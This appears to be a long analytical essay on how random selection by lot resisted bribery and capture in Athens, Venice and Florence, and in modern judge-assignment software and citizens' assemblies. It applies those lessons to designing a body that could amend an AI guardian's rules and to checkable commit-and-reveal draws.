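Hansen believes that the nomothetai always came from the 6,000 sworn jurors. His best evidence is in the same speech against Timocrates, where the manuscripts contain the text of a law requiring that nomothetai be people who have taken the jurors' oath. The figure of 1,001 comes from a decree a few paragraphs later. He also argues that if the city had drawn nomothetai from all adult citizens, as MacDowell thought, it would have had to issue them a third kind of bronze ticket, and the many surviving tickets include none of that kind. Hansen concludes that the jurors' tickets served for the daily draw of both juries and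 nomothetai.

Canevaro and Esu (2018), in *Extreme Democracy and Mixed Constitution in Theory and Practice*, argue instead that the nomothetai were the Assembly itself, meeting in a special session under another name. If so, there was no draw, and whoever turned up could vote. They regard the law in the speech against Timocrates as the only supposed evidence that the nomothetai were sworn jurors, and they believe it is a forgery made long after the trial.

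The suspicion of forgery comes from the line counts that ancient scribes kept when they copied speeches. A clerk read the relevant laws aloud during a trial, and the manuscripts of some speeches include what look like the texts of those laws. The scribes marked every hundredth line with a letter, so if there are more than a hundred lines between two letters, somebody added text after the first edition. The law about sworn jurors and the decree with the figure of 1,001 were both added this way.

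A later addition could still be a copy of a genuine law, so Canevaro also compared each document with the orator's summary of it and with the language of Athenian inscriptions. He judged that these two failed the comparison. The law requires a yearly vote on whether the existing laws are sufficient. Canevaro finds no such requirement in Demosthenes' summary, and inscriptions show that nomothetai passed laws at other times of the year, in one case in the last month of the year.

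Hansen (2016), in *The Authenticity of the Law about Nomothesia inserted in Demosthenes Against Timokrates*, answers that the yearly vote was one of several ways to start the process, so laws from other months prove nothing. He thinks Demosthenes and the document describe the same vote with a different emphasis, because Demosthenes was concerned only with Timocrates' new law.

Hansen is even more sceptical about the test of language, because very few Athenian laws survive on stone and a genuine legal term can easily be missing from the inscriptions. He lists 36 terms that appear in the orators' speeches but not in the inscriptions, including *dekasmos*, the offence of bribing a jury. The number 6,000 is missing too, although it appears in a document that Canevaro accepts as genuine. Hansen also cites a passage that does not depend on the disputed documents. In his speech against a law of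 Leptines, Demosthenes tells the jury that under an old law, sworn jurors approved new laws. But Hansen admits that Demosthenes twisted the facts to make the jurors believe they could replace Leptines' law themselves.

Another piece of evidence about who the nomothetai were depends on the ending of a Greek word. Aeschines describes how officials call an Assembly when two laws conflict. In the manuscripts, they call it by "writing nomothetai" on the notice, but an editor later changed the ending to give "for nomothetai". The historian Marcel Piérart kept the original ending and inferred that nomothetai was a label for the meeting itself. P. J. Rhodes replied that the same words could mean putting nomothetai on the agenda. *Once Again on Aristotle and the Identity of the Athenian Nomothetai* (Canevaro and Esu, 2023) argues that the procedure Aeschines describes makes sense only if the nomothetai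 were a session of the Assembly.

The show of hands also fits their theory, because the Assembly usually voted that way and juries never did. This isn't decisive, since the Assembly used secret ballots for some matters, such as grants of citizenship. They also ask why the *Constitution of the Athenians*, which describes the drawing of jurors down to the colour of their staffs, never mentions the nomothetai. The omission is strange if the nomothetai were a separate body, but not if they were the Assembly, which the work already covers. Gertrud Dietze-Mager, who defends the older view, believes that Aristotle left the nomothetai out deliberately because they did not suit his picture of a democracy without restraint.

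On the other side, seven surviving laws on stone open with the formula "resolved by the nomothetai", where a decree would name the Assembly or the Council. This wording is easier to understand if the nomothetai were a separate body. But Canevaro, replying to *Were 4th century nomothetai selected by lot?*, a post on a blog for supporters of sortition, gives an example of one body using two names. The assembly of Halaisa, a Greek city in Sicily, called itself the association of the priests of Apollo for certain business, with the same numbers and procedures. He thinks the Athenians kept the old title because tradition held that laws should be made by lawmakers, not by just any meeting.

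He does not claim to be certain. He calls his interpretation the most economical one, but accepts that the nomothetai could have been a committee of the Assembly, chosen in some unknown way, as Stephen Lambert, a specialist in Greek inscriptions, suggested. His view has also changed, since in 2011 he still wrote that a body of nomothetai ratified laws and the Assembly did not. Canevaro and Esu report that most scholars now reject the disputed law. They are parties to the argument, but even Carawan, who reconstructs the procedure differently, no longer takes the text at face value. Hansen's panel drawn by lot remains possible, but it has lost its most direct support, and the figure of 1,001 is not an established fact.

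### What the precedent is worth

If Hansen is right, a body chosen by lot amended Athens' laws for about eighty years. Athens drew a large panel from 6,000 known people for one session, to choose between two texts that the public had been able to read for weeks. An attacker who had bought 2,400 jurors (40 percent) would expect about 400 of them on a panel of 1,001 and have practically no chance of getting the 501 needed for a majority.

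Voting by show of hands weakened this protection. An attacker could see who had kept a bargain, something the bronze discs prevented in the courts. He also needed only more hands than the other side, not a majority of the panel. In the example above, if 250 of the 601 honest members kept their hands down and the rest supported the old law, the attacker's 400 would win against 351. An amendment body that copied Athens would do better to require a majority of all members and a secret ballot.

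If Canevaro and Esu are right, the nomothetai were safe from bribery mainly because there were so many of them. Canevaro cites Hansen's finding that average attendance at the Assembly was comfortably above 6,000. But an open meeting is easier to pack than a panel chosen by lot. Suppose 1,500 of 30,000 citizens belong to a faction. If they all go to a meeting of 6,000, they make up a quarter of it, whereas a random sample of 1,001 citizens would include about 50 of them, or 5%.

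Even on this reading, lotteries protected the laws at other points. *Athenian Constitutionalism* (2019), a post on the same blog, reproduces Canevaro's list of stages, which begins with the Council chosen by lot. Its members served for a year and anyone could learn their names, so a briber had plenty of time to reach them. The courts were better protected. In *Were 4th century nomothetai selected by lot?*, Sutherland summarises Canevaro and Esu as saying that juries chosen by lot repealed old laws and the Assembly made new ones. To replace a law, a proposer had to persuade a jury to cancel the old one and then win over the nomothetai, and an opponent could still ask another jury to strike down the new law.

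Athens would then be a precedent for a randomly drawn panel that can veto changes but not make them. An attacker would have to corrupt both a mass meeting and a jury drawn that morning to force a change through, but only the jury to keep the old law. A supermajority rule likewise makes it easier to block a change than to pass one. Still, the random draw and secret vote made even the jury hard to bribe.

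Sutherland had modelled a proposal for modern lawmaking on Hansen's account, and he worried in the comments on his post that advocates of sortition would lose their historical precedent. One reader replied that he had seen Athens as a precedent long before he heard of the nomothetai, because people chosen by lot already made important decisions in the ordinary courts. The courts are also the better model for resisting bribery, since historians know far more about how they worked.

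Athens lost both its juries and its nomothetai, at least in their old form, after Macedon defeated it in 322 BC. The Macedonian regent Antipater restricted full citizenship to men who owned at least 2,000 drachmas, which left about 9,000 citizens. Canevaro points out that these were too few to supply 6,000 jurors over the age of thirty every year. He argues that the old way of making laws ended then for good, but Hansen thinks it continued into the third century. Antipater did not have to bribe jurors or tamper with an allotment machine, because he could decide who was eligible for the lottery.

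## What did the lotteries in the election of the Doge of Venice protect against?

The lotteries in the election of the Doge mainly stopped anyone from knowing in advance who would cast the deciding votes. They also gave a minority faction some chance of winning, which it would not have had in a majority vote of the nobles. This suited Venice, where rival groups of families had to share one city. For a body that amends an AI guardian's rules, it is a drawback, because an attacker who controls a minority of the electors would also have some chance of winning.

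Venice was a republic run by its nobles, who sat in the Great Council. The council had 480 members in 1268 and later more than two thousand. From 1268 until the Republic fell in 1797, the nobles chose the Doge, their head of state, through five lotteries and five votes.

### The ten rounds

Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, set out the procedure as follows.

| Round | Who acts | What they do |
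|---|---|---|
| 1 | Great Council members aged 30 or over | draw lots to pick 30 |
| 2 | the 30 | draw lots to pick 9 |
| 3 | the 9 | elect 40, each with at least 7 approvals |
| 4 | the 40 | draw lots to pick 12 |
| 5 | the 12 | elect 25, each with at least 9 approvals |
| 6 | the 25 | draw lots to pick 9 |
| 7 | the 9 | elect 45, each with at least 7 approvals |
| 8 | the 45 | draw lots to pick 11 |
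| 9 | the 11 | elect 41, each with at least 9 approvals |
| 10 | the 41 | elect the Doge with at least 25 approvals |

A chronicle of the first such election, reprinted in Fordham's *The Chronicles of Venice*, describes the draws. Each member of the Council took a ball of wax, and thirty of the balls contained a slip of parchment marked "Lector". Officials broke the balls open in front of everyone, and the men with empty ones dropped out. In the chronicle, eight of the twelve agree on each name, instead of the nine in the table.

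The votes let the nobles' opinions count, and the lotteries made the final college hard to predict. Each vote enlarged the group with people its members approved of, and the lottery that followed removed most of them at random. A man whom the nine put among the forty had three chances in ten of remaining after the next draw, so a bribe for that seat would probably be wasted. Mowbray and Gollmann suspect a practical reason for the seemingly redundant pair of draws at the start, which is that 480 balls are hard to mix properly in an urn and thirty are much easier.

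Venice added the lotteries after almost a century of changes to its elections. According to Molinari (2019), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, the nobles took the vote away from a popular assembly after the Doge's assassination in 1172 and gave it to eleven men appointed by the Great Council. From 1178 the Council named four men, who chose forty, who elected the Doge. An attacker could then start by corrupting only four people, and anyone could find out who they were.

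The 1268 rules also barred two members of one family from sitting in the same college and a nominee's relatives from voting on him. Officials locked the voters in a wing of the Doge's palace, boarded up the windows and set up beds and a kitchen. Campaigning was a crime against the state. The first nine rounds took about three days. The forty-one then stayed inside until they agreed, usually within hours or days, though in 1618 they needed thirty days. A briber outside might learn their names, but he could not easily reach them. As long as the guards were honest, outsiders had little time to bribe or threaten the electors, and the electors did not have to hurry.

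### A lottery among electors for an office held for life

The lotteries protected only the selection of the Doge. The office did not rotate, and a Doge served until he died or, in a few cases, had to resign, so anyone who wanted to bribe or threaten him knew who he was and had years to do it. An amendment body whose members served for life would have the same weakness, even if a college drawn by lot had appointed them.

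Venetians limited the danger partly by electing old men. The average age at election between 1400 and 1600 was 72, according to a London Review of Books review of Robert Finlay's *Politics in Renaissance Venice*. In 1618 one candidate, who at 63 seemed too young, walked with a stoop in the weeks before the vote. *Long live the doge?* (Smith, Crowley and Leguizamon, 2020) describes death as a binding but informal term limit.

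Mowbray and Gollmann calculate that the 75 Doges elected after 1268 served 6.85 years on average, compared with 11.35 for the 43 before them. The lotteries may not be why terms became shorter. *It's a Doge's Life* (Merelo-Guervós, 2023) dates the change to around 1329, sixty years after the new procedure began and just after a series of laws had closed the Great Council to most new families.

### How many electors must an attacker corrupt?

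The computer scientists Mowbray and Gollmann studied Venice because networks of computers often have to elect one machine as leader. If the machines vote by simple majority, a virus that infects just over half of them always controls the result. Mowbray and Gollmann wanted a method under which such an attack would sometimes fail.

They measure resilience by the share of electors an attacker must corrupt to have a given chance of installing his candidate. They assume two factions, each loyal to one candidate throughout. A faction that can supply enough approvals in a college fills as much of the next one as it can with its own people. If neither faction can, they split the next college in proportion to their seats. A simple majority of the final college of forty-one then picks the Doge. In the worst case for the attacker, every honest elector backs the rival.

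Under these assumptions, the attacker's chance depends only on how many of the nine men who vote in round three belong to him, provided each faction has at least 43 members. If he holds a share q of a large electorate, his chance of winning is

P = Σ C(9, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)⁹⁻ⁱ × aᵢ, added up over every i from 0 to 9,

where aᵢ is the chance that a faction with i of the nine seats ends up with the Doge. With two seats or fewer it is zero, and with seven or more the faction is certain to win. For three, four, five and six seats it is about 0.20, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.80.

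If the attacker holds a third of the electors, he gets three of the nine seats in 27.3 percent of draws, four in 20.5 percent, five in 10.2 percent, six in 3.4 percent, and seven or more in 0.8 percent. Multiplying each figure by the matching aᵢ, his chance of winning with i seats, gives 5.3, 8.0, 6.2, 2.7 and 0.8 percent. He therefore wins about 23 percent of the time, whereas he would never win a simple majority vote of all the electors.

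The table below repeats the calculation for other shares and adds two methods that Mowbray and Gollmann use for comparison. One is a simple majority vote of all electors. In the other, every elector writes down a name and an official draws one ballot, which decides the election. The last column covers a single draw of 41 electors who decide by simple majority, calculated with the binomial formula for sampling from a pool.

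| Attacker's share of electors | Venetian procedure | Vote of all electors | One ballot drawn | 41 drawn once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 0% | 20% | under 0.001% |
| 33% | 23% | 0% | 33% | 1.4% |
| 40% | 33% | 0% | 40% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 67% | 100% | 60% | 90.3% |
| 67% | 77% | 100% | 67% | 98.6% |
| 80% | 93% | 100% | 80% | over 99.99% |

Against an attacker who controls less than half of the electors, the Venetian procedure does better than drawing one ballot but worse than a vote of everyone. It also does worse than a single draw of 41 electors, because each extra round adds another chance that a small college will be unrepresentative. Against an attacker who controls more than half, the procedure does better than a vote of everyone but worse than drawing one ballot. An attacker with two thirds of the electors still fails about 23 percent of the time.

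In Mowbray and Gollmann's model, a faction that has 43 supporters from different families and wins seven of the nine seats in round three controls every later committee, so it could name the next Doge at that point. A Cato Institute commentary argues that no committee before the final forty-one could predict how its choices would affect the result, so its members had little reason to vote for narrow gain. That may be true of a noble acting alone, but a faction with this much control could predict the result.

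### When one success is enough

An attacker's 23 percent chance of success matters little if a bad result can be reversed. A computer network can elect a new leader, and Venice elected a new Doge every seven years on average. But no later vote could reverse an amendment that abolishes further amendments. An attacker who keeps control of a third of the electors and can try five times has about a 73 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A simple majority vote of all the electors would stop him every time, as long as the other two thirds stayed united.

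The lottery also protects less than it seems to against an attacker who controls a majority of the electors. One who controls two thirds has about a 99 percent chance of succeeding within three attempts. The lottery delays him, which helps only if the delay is long enough for someone to discover the corruption and remove the corrupt electors from the pool.

Much of the minority's chance comes from Venice's need to elect a Doge, which forced the two sides to bargain when neither had enough votes. An attacker with a third of the electors almost never gets seven of the nine seats. Nearly all of his 23 percent chance comes from draws that give him between three and six, when neither side can elect anyone alone. An amendment body doesn't need such bargains because it can leave the old rule in force. If nine people drawn by lot needed seven votes for any change, an attacker with a third of the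 pool could force one through in under 1 percent of draws, but he could block one in about 62 percent.

### What the procedure did for factions

Mowbray and Gollmann regard the minority's chance as a strength, and for a city it probably was, because a faction that could never win would have had less reason to accept the result. In an electorate of 480, a minority of 138 was more likely than not to reach a college where the majority had to negotiate with it. A candidate with fewer than 21 supporters had no chance, because he could not get a majority in the final college of 41.

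They also asked how large a faction its members would want. Suppose a winning candidate divides a fixed reward among his followers. Under a simple majority, the followers do best with just over half the electors, since anyone beyond that takes a share without improving the odds of winning. Under the Venetian procedure, recruits beyond a majority still improve the odds, and the best size is 357 of 480, about three quarters. This encourages broad alliances. But if the reward is a bribe, those who have taken it also have a reason to keep recruiting others long after they have a majority.

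Molinari separates the effect of the lottery from that of the supermajority. She studies a simpler election, in which one lottery picks a college, which then elects a winner by a required share of votes. She assumes that if neither faction reaches that share, each wins with a probability equal to its share of the college. She proves that a minority's chance of winning never exceeds its share of the whole electorate, and that raising the required share brings its chance closer to that limit.

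Her model shows how a lottery reduces the incentive to bribe voters. Suppose 100 people vote directly and a candidate needs 80 votes. A faction of 20 has no chance of electing its candidate, because the other 80 can elect theirs without it. A faction of 21 can block them, and in her model its chance jumps to 21 percent, so the twenty-first vote is worth a large bribe. When a lottery picks the voters, each additional supporter raises the chance only slightly, so no single vote is worth as much. This protection ends once the names are drawn. The twenty-fifth vote among the forty-one is then worth a large bribe again, and only the locked doors keep bribers away from the electors.

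One explanation for requiring 25 votes out of 41 is that it prevented voting cycles, in which each option loses to some other option. In 1988 the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed that a suitably chosen supermajority can prevent such cycles and produce a single winner. Coggins and Perali (1998), in *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, found that the Venetian threshold agrees with Caplin and Nalebuff's formula for that supermajority. Under that rule, no rival could have won 25 votes in a straight contest against the new Doge, so the losers could not easily have united behind someone else. The result depends on how voters' preferences are distributed, and a bribed voter might not vote according to his preferences.

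Nobody in 1268 could have known the theorem, and Mowbray and Gollmann suggest a simpler reason for requiring 25 votes. Tradition counted 24 founding families, and no family could have two members in a college, so the founding families could not supply all 25 votes and choose a Doge on their own.

Judging by factions' chances of winning, many of the rounds were unnecessary. Mowbray and Gollmann designed a version with seven rounds, in which colleges of nine and 45 alternate after the first draw and every vote by the nine needs seven approvals. A faction of any size has almost the same chance of winning in this version as in the original, with a difference of less than 0.001. They suggest that the extra complexity was partly "security theatre", the security expert Bruce Schneier's term for measures that make people feel safe without making them safer. The long ritual let the nobles show one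 another that they took the choice seriously and would obey the winner. Some of Athens' extra draws may have had a similar purpose, but the evidence is stronger for Venice because of this calculation.

### The boy who drew the lots

Mowbray and Gollmann argue that the easiest way to attack the procedure was through the person who drew the lots. From 1328, a boy called the *balotino* drew them. On election day, the youngest member of the inner council prayed at St Mark's Basilica, and the first boy he saw afterwards became the *balotino*. Since everyone knew the time and place, a faction could have trained a boy to favour its members and sent him there at the right moment.

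Mowbray and Gollmann say that an appointed noble drew the lots before 1328, and that the city presumably feared he would cheat. But the chronicle in the Fordham collection already has an eleven-year-old child drawing wax balls from a hat in 1268. Perhaps the 1328 rule only settled how to choose the boy. A boy trained to cheat would have undone the protection of three of the five lotteries in that account. In the other two, the Council and then the thirty drew their own balls. Mowbray and Gollmann suggest that several nobles should have picked the meeting place at the last minute, and that others should have been allowed to object to a suspicious boy. They do not report that anyone tried the attack, and rigged draws elsewhere give better evidence of how such frauds work.

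### Vote-selling among the nobles

Nobles still solicited and sold votes despite the lotteries. Every day leading nobles met lesser ones on Piazza San Marco to ask for their votes, a custom known as *broglio*. Finlay's history relies heavily on the diary that the nobleman Marin Sanudo kept from 1496 to 1533. Sanudo wrote of a group of poor nobles nicknamed the "Switzers" because they sold their votes as readily as Swiss mercenaries sold their military service. Their leaders tipped their hats in the Great Council to signal whom to elect and tugged their beards to signal whom to defeat.

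These men were selling votes for offices in the Council, where the voters were known, met often and could watch one another. The election of the Doge had none of these features, and Molinari reports that serious scandals there were rare and came mostly during the Republic's decline. This is the best historical evidence that the lotteries and the locked doors worked, but both kinds of election drew on the same nobles. A patron who already had a hundred loyal clients did not need to know which of them the lottery would pick. Molinari notes that the old noble houses, the *Longhi*, often voted together in the Council and fought the newer ones, the *Curti*, over the dogeship. The lotteries could by chance reduce or increase such a bloc's share of the final college, but they could not remove it from the pool.

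The lotteries also did not limit what the forty-one electors could do once they met. In 1423 Francesco Foscari had 17 votes in the ninth ballot and 26 in the tenth, which made him Doge. People claimed that his supporters had been voting for a candidate nobody wanted, so that others would back Foscari as the lesser evil, and had then all switched to Foscari at once. He served for 34 years, longer than any other Doge, until he was forced to abdicate.

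Money seems to have mattered more in later elections. Giovanni Pesaro, elected in 1658, had a record of corruption, but he promised his own money for the war against the Ottomans. Merelo-Guervós thinks he may have been the first Doge to owe his election to his wealth, though publicly offering to pay for a war is different from secretly bribing electors. In 1779 Paolo Renier won 40 of the 41 votes on the first ballot. According to the popular history site Italy On This Day, people widely believed that he had bought them. Nobody can check this rumour from the count, but the cheap offers Dal Bó describes would produce a nearly unanimous vote like this one.

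The low number of scandals may also reflect how little there was to gain from the office. The law tightly restricted what a Doge could do and kept him from profiting, and he had to pay state expenses himself. Some nobles did not want the job. A state or company that wanted to change an AI guardian's rules could gain far more than any Venetian family gained from a Doge, so it would have reason to try methods nobody in Venice thought worthwhile.

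## How can the lottery itself be rigged, and how can a draw be checked?

An attacker can rig a lottery by deciding whose names go in, by fixing or repeating the draw, or by influencing who accepts a seat and who replaces those who refuse. Venice tried to protect the draw by having a boy pick the lots. In fifteenth-century Florence, a ruling family captured a political lottery, and the crucial step was filling the bags from which officials drew the names. Modern methods let anyone check that a draw was conducted honestly, but not that the right names were in it.

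### The bags of Florence

*Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2022) describes the *Tratte*, the mixture of election and lottery that Florence used to fill its highest offices. Three bodies with 37 members in all ran the city, and their terms lasted two, three or four months. Usually every five years, neighbourhoods and guilds submitted lists of citizens for a review known as the scrutiny. A commission made up of the members of the three bodies and 80 prominent citizens they had picked voted on each name. Names that won a majority went into bags, with separate bags for different offices, neighbourhoods and groups of guilds.

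When a term ended, a notary drew new names while the sitting officials watched. If the man drawn was dead, absent, too young, behind with his taxes or only recently out of office, the notary drew again. From 1374 a man could also refuse by paying a fine. The records show 34,546 draws for 10,375 terms of office between 1393 and 1479, so about seven draws in ten did not fill a seat.

Historians believe the draws were random until at least the late 1420s. Around that time Cosimo de' Medici, a banker, became the city's largest lender. In 1433 a government that included randomly drawn allies of the rival Albizzi family exiled him. The next year the lottery produced a government that included friends of the Medici, which recalled him and exiled the head of the Albizzi.

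Cosimo left the lottery in place when he returned. Rubinstein (2023), in *The government of Florence under the Medici (1434 to 1494)*, examines the controls that the family gradually built around it. The most important officials were the *accoppiatori*, who sorted the approved names into bags. The Medici had trusted men in this job and, for long periods, let them put so few names into the bags for the top offices that the result was hardly in doubt. Suppose a bag for one seat holds 100 names, 30 of them Medici supporters. A supporter then wins the seat in 30 percent of draws. If the *accoppiatori* cut the bag to ten names, all supporters, a supporter wins every time, even though a citizen watching the notary sees a fair draw.

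Until the end of the 1420s, the notaries drew Medici supporters and opponents about equally often. After that, the supporters' share rose and the opponents' share fell. Belloc and colleagues tested whether each surname came up more or less often than chance would explain. In both 1427–1456 and 1457–1479, every family of known allegiance that came up unusually often belonged to the Medici faction. In the later period, every family of known allegiance that came up unusually rarely belonged to the Medici's opponents.

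Counting the families in office would not have revealed the capture. The number rose from 387 before 1427 to 437 in the next three decades, and power was, if anything, slightly less concentrated than before. The Medici had let in 145 families that had previously held no seats, many of them rich and newly taxed, and these families took about a fifth of the seats. To see the problem, an observer needed to know which side each family was on.

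The Medici faction also profited from the capture. Before the Medici took control, the Republic paid lenders about the same interest whatever their politics, but afterwards it paid members of the faction significantly more. Belloc and colleagues estimate that the faction diverted between 2.75 and 10.6 percent of direct taxes. This rough estimate assumes that a third of the link between office and wealth came from such favours.

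For an AI guardian, the equivalent of the accoppiatori would be whoever keeps the register of eligible people. Requiring members to have technical training or a security clearance gives control over eligibility to the people who award those qualifications. Disqualifying people is just as useful to an attacker. In Florence, rejections for unpaid taxes rose sharply from the end of the 1420s, mainly because the city had begun keeping better tax records, but Belloc and colleagues can't exclude that officials used some of the rejections against political opponents.

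### Software that assigns judges

Many courts assign cases to judges at random, for much the same reason that Athens assigned juries to cases on the day of the trial. Bulgaria introduced electronic systems for this in all its courts after well-documented abuses in case assignment. According to the European Commission's *Bulgaria* (2015), a technical report on judicial reform, one danger was that someone could repeat the draw until the desired judge came up. With ten judges, that takes ten draws on average.

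Redrawing would also defeat the protection of a large panel. If 40 percent of a pool is corrupt, someone who can secretly rerun the software needs roughly 330,000 draws to get a panel of 501 with a corrupt majority. A computer can make that many draws in minutes.

In 2014 Bulgaria introduced automatic alerts to notify its Supreme Judicial Council, which manages the courts, of every case assignment. BTA's *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System* reported that in November the Sofia City Court appeared to have bypassed the procedure in the prominent insolvency case of Corporate Commercial Bank, and that the council had received no alert. The court blamed its internet connection, but the council's check found no evidence of a connection problem.

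According to the European Commission's *On Progress in Bulgaria under the Co-operation and Verification Mechanism* (2015), an audit in March 2013 had already found specific flaws at the Sofia City Court, but nobody had followed them up. The Commission noted that outsiders, not the council, had drawn attention to the problem, and it recommended that external security experts test the replacement system. In *Unauthorized Intervention in the Random Case Assignment Software is Possible*, the Bulgarian NGO BILI also concluded, after inspecting three courts, that the software could be tampered with. None of this establishes who chose the judge in the bank case or why.

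In Poland the dispute has been about secrecy. The Ministry of Justice's system, known as SLPS, has assigned judges since January 2018. The Moje Państwo Foundation (2021), an NGO, cites media reports that SLPS had picked the same judge several times in politically sensitive trials of the same person. This can happen by chance, since with ten available judges, a defendant's second case has a one in ten chance of going to the judge who got the first. But without the records of all the draws and the rules behind them, nobody outside the ministry could tell whether the repeated picks were due to chance or manipulation.

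Polish courts at first let the ministry keep its judge-allocation algorithm secret. Sieć Obywatelska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm* reports that one reason was a fear that disclosure might let outsiders interfere with the draws. That fear makes sense only if the system's security depends on nobody knowing how it works. A well-designed lottery can publish its entire program, as long as attackers can't learn the random number in advance. After four years the foundation won, and the Supreme Administrative Court ordered the ministry to disclose a step-by-step description of the algorithm, though the source code stayed unpublished.

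A later case tested whether such a description is enough. A Warsaw court's governing college had released a judge from 100 cases without giving reasons. SLPS redistributed them, and most went to one colleague, according to TVN24's *Sprawa odsunięcia sędzi. Opinia rzecznika TSUE*. She doubted that a court composed this way was lawful and put the question to the EU's Court of Justice. Its Advocate General, Dean Spielmann, who advises the judges, thought that publishing the algorithm and the reports of each draw made the system transparent enough without the source code. He objected to the step before the draw, because releasing a judge without criteria or reasons could let someone interfere, even if the released judge had agreed. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* explains that if someone improperly removes the first judge, choosing the second at random makes the whole result look like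 chance.

The Court ruled on 15 October 2026. Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026) reports that the Court accepted the reassigned court as independent and lawfully established where the first judge had asked to be released, even though the new judge could not challenge the reassignment. The Court also expected the system to run on transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference.

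Spielmann's standard seems too low for a guardian's amendment body. A published algorithm describes what the software should do, but a report produced by the same software can't prove that it did so. An outsider needs the list of names and the random number to repeat the calculation and check the result.

### Volunteers, replacements and refusals

Even a perfect draw produces only a list of people to invite. Some will decline and others will leave later, and they must be replaced. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which advised parliament on constitutional and policy questions, had 99 members drawn from the public. It replaced members 53 times between October 2016 and 2018, according to its *Selection of members*.

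A polling company, RED C, recruited the members of the Citizens' Assembly. Its interviewers were supposed to start at a random address in each assigned area, call at regular intervals along the street, and choose at random within the household. They were not allowed to recruit friends or relatives together or accept people who applied. The Citizens' Assembly (2018) said that over the Christmas period one recruiter instead found seven of the 13 new members for the January meeting by telephone, through the recruiter's own friends and family.

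RED C also ran checks on new recruits, but the seven still attended the meeting and voted. A randomised check by the assembly's own staff exposed them. The assembly removed all seven, and its chair, the judge Mary Laffoy, declared that the majority view on four questions could no longer be determined. Two of those majorities had been 52 and 51 percent. Seven people are just over 7 percent of an assembly of 99, enough to reverse either result.

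The Irish Times' *Citizens' Assembly chair has 'full confidence' in recruitment process* reported that RED C suspended the recruiter and that its audit found no other cases. Nobody has shown that the recruiter wanted to influence the votes, but an attacker could have exploited the same situation, in which replacements were needed quickly and one person could choose seven of them. A safer method is to draw a long reserve list at the same time as the panel and fill each vacancy with the next name on it.

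For its 2023 assembly, Ireland wrote to 20,000 randomly selected households and chose 99 members from the volunteers by stratified selection, in which organisers set quotas for factors such as gender, age and geography so that the panel resembles the population. The random mailing limits packing, because an attacker can't choose who gets a letter, but a group that volunteers at a higher rate will still be overrepresented among the volunteers. Suppose 5 percent of the households support a movement and half of them volunteer, while only 4 percent of the others do. The movement then supplies 500 of 1,260 volunteers, or about 40 percent. Quotas for age and gender won't correct this if the movement has members of every age and both sexes.

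Refusals have the same effect. Suppose 30 percent of a pool is corrupt. If corrupt people always accept a seat and honest people accept half the time, 46 percent of those who accept are corrupt. The chance of a corrupt majority on a panel of 101 then rises from about one in 100,000 to about 22 percent. Pay, job protection and fines for refusing, like those in Florence, therefore help keep a panel honest as well as representative.

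Quotas also give volunteers a reason to lie. Suppose a panel of 20 is drawn from 100 volunteers, 80 of whom have a degree, although only half the population does. If graduates and non-graduates each get ten seats, a graduate has a 12.5 percent chance of selection and a non-graduate 50 percent. A graduate who hides the degree competes with the 20 non-graduates for ten seats, which raises the chance to about 48 percent. If ten graduates from one faction all hide their degrees, they can expect 3.3 seats between them instead of 1.25.

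Real assemblies combine several quotas, so organisers can't hold a separate lottery for each group. *Fair Algorithms for Selecting Citizens' Assemblies* (2021), by the computer scientists Bailey Flanigan and Ariel Procaccia and their co-authors, describes a method for choosing among whole panels that meet every quota. It sets the odds of choosing each panel so that volunteers' chances are as equal as possible. One version, leximin, raises the lowest individual chance as far as it can, then the next lowest, and so on. By the time the paper appeared, organisers had used the researchers' software for more than 40 assemblies.

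In *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (2024), Flanigan, Procaccia and two colleagues found that leximin is highly open to manipulation, since a volunteer may greatly improve their chance of selection by lying about their traits. They proposed rules that also keep the highest chances of selection down. The most anyone can gain by lying under these rules shrinks as more people volunteer, in proportion to 1/n^(1 − 1/p), where n is the number of volunteers and p is a setting of the algorithm. With p = 2, four times as many volunteers halve the possible gain. Checking documents would stop many of these lies more directly. Neither remedy works against a faction whose members truthfully report their age and education but don't reveal their allegiance.

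### A draw that anyone can repeat

A checkable draw starts with a numbered register of the pool, fixed before anyone knows the random number. If officials could reorder the list afterwards, they could move a friend to the winning position. Publishing the register lets people look for missing, duplicate or invented names, but it also gives attackers a list of people to study. The organisers can instead publish a digital fingerprint of the register, a short code calculated from the full list that changes if anyone alters an entry. They can then give each person proof that their entry is included, but independent auditors still have to look for invented people.

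The random number should come from several parties who distrust one another. For a pool of 1,000 people numbered 0 to 999, an election office might pick 417, a university 902 and a newspaper 256. The sum is 1,575, and the remainder after dividing by 1,000 is 575, so person 575 gets the seat. One honest party is enough to make the draw fair, as long as the others choose without knowing its number. If the university picks at random, for example, every remainder is equally likely whatever the other two chose.

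That condition fails if they announce their numbers in turn. The newspaper, speaking last, would know that the others add up to 1,319. To seat a friend whose number is 123, it would announce 804.

Commit-and-reveal prevents this. Each party first publishes a fingerprint of its number, which commits it to that number without revealing it. Each adds a long random string to its number before calculating the fingerprint, because otherwise anyone could test all 1,000 possible numbers and see which one matched. Once all three fingerprints are public, the parties reveal their numbers and strings, and everyone checks that these match the fingerprints, so the newspaper can no longer switch to 804.

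The newspaper can still refuse to reveal its number. Once the other two have revealed theirs, it knows that revealing its 256 will seat person 575. If it stays silent and the organisers use the remaining two numbers, person 319 gets the seat instead. The newspaper can therefore choose between these two people, but no one else.

That choice matters more when the number determines a whole panel. In practice the parties would use far longer numbers, and a published program would use the total to put the entire register in random order. The first names would be seated and the next ones held in reserve. Suppose the panel has nine seats and 40 percent of the pool is corrupt. An attacker who controls the last party to reveal can have it reveal or stay silent, and these two tries raise the chance of a corrupt majority from 27 to 46 percent. Controlling the last three parties gives the attacker eight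 combinations to choose from and raises the chance to about 92 percent. Even the panel of 501 is vulnerable if enough parties take part. An attacker who controls the last 20 can compare more than a million panels in advance and has about a 96 percent chance of finding one with a corrupt majority.

Organisers can demand a deposit that a party loses if it stays silent, but a state that wants to rewrite a guardian's rules might accept that loss. Rerunning the draw without the silent party doesn't solve the problem either, because it gives the attacker another try.

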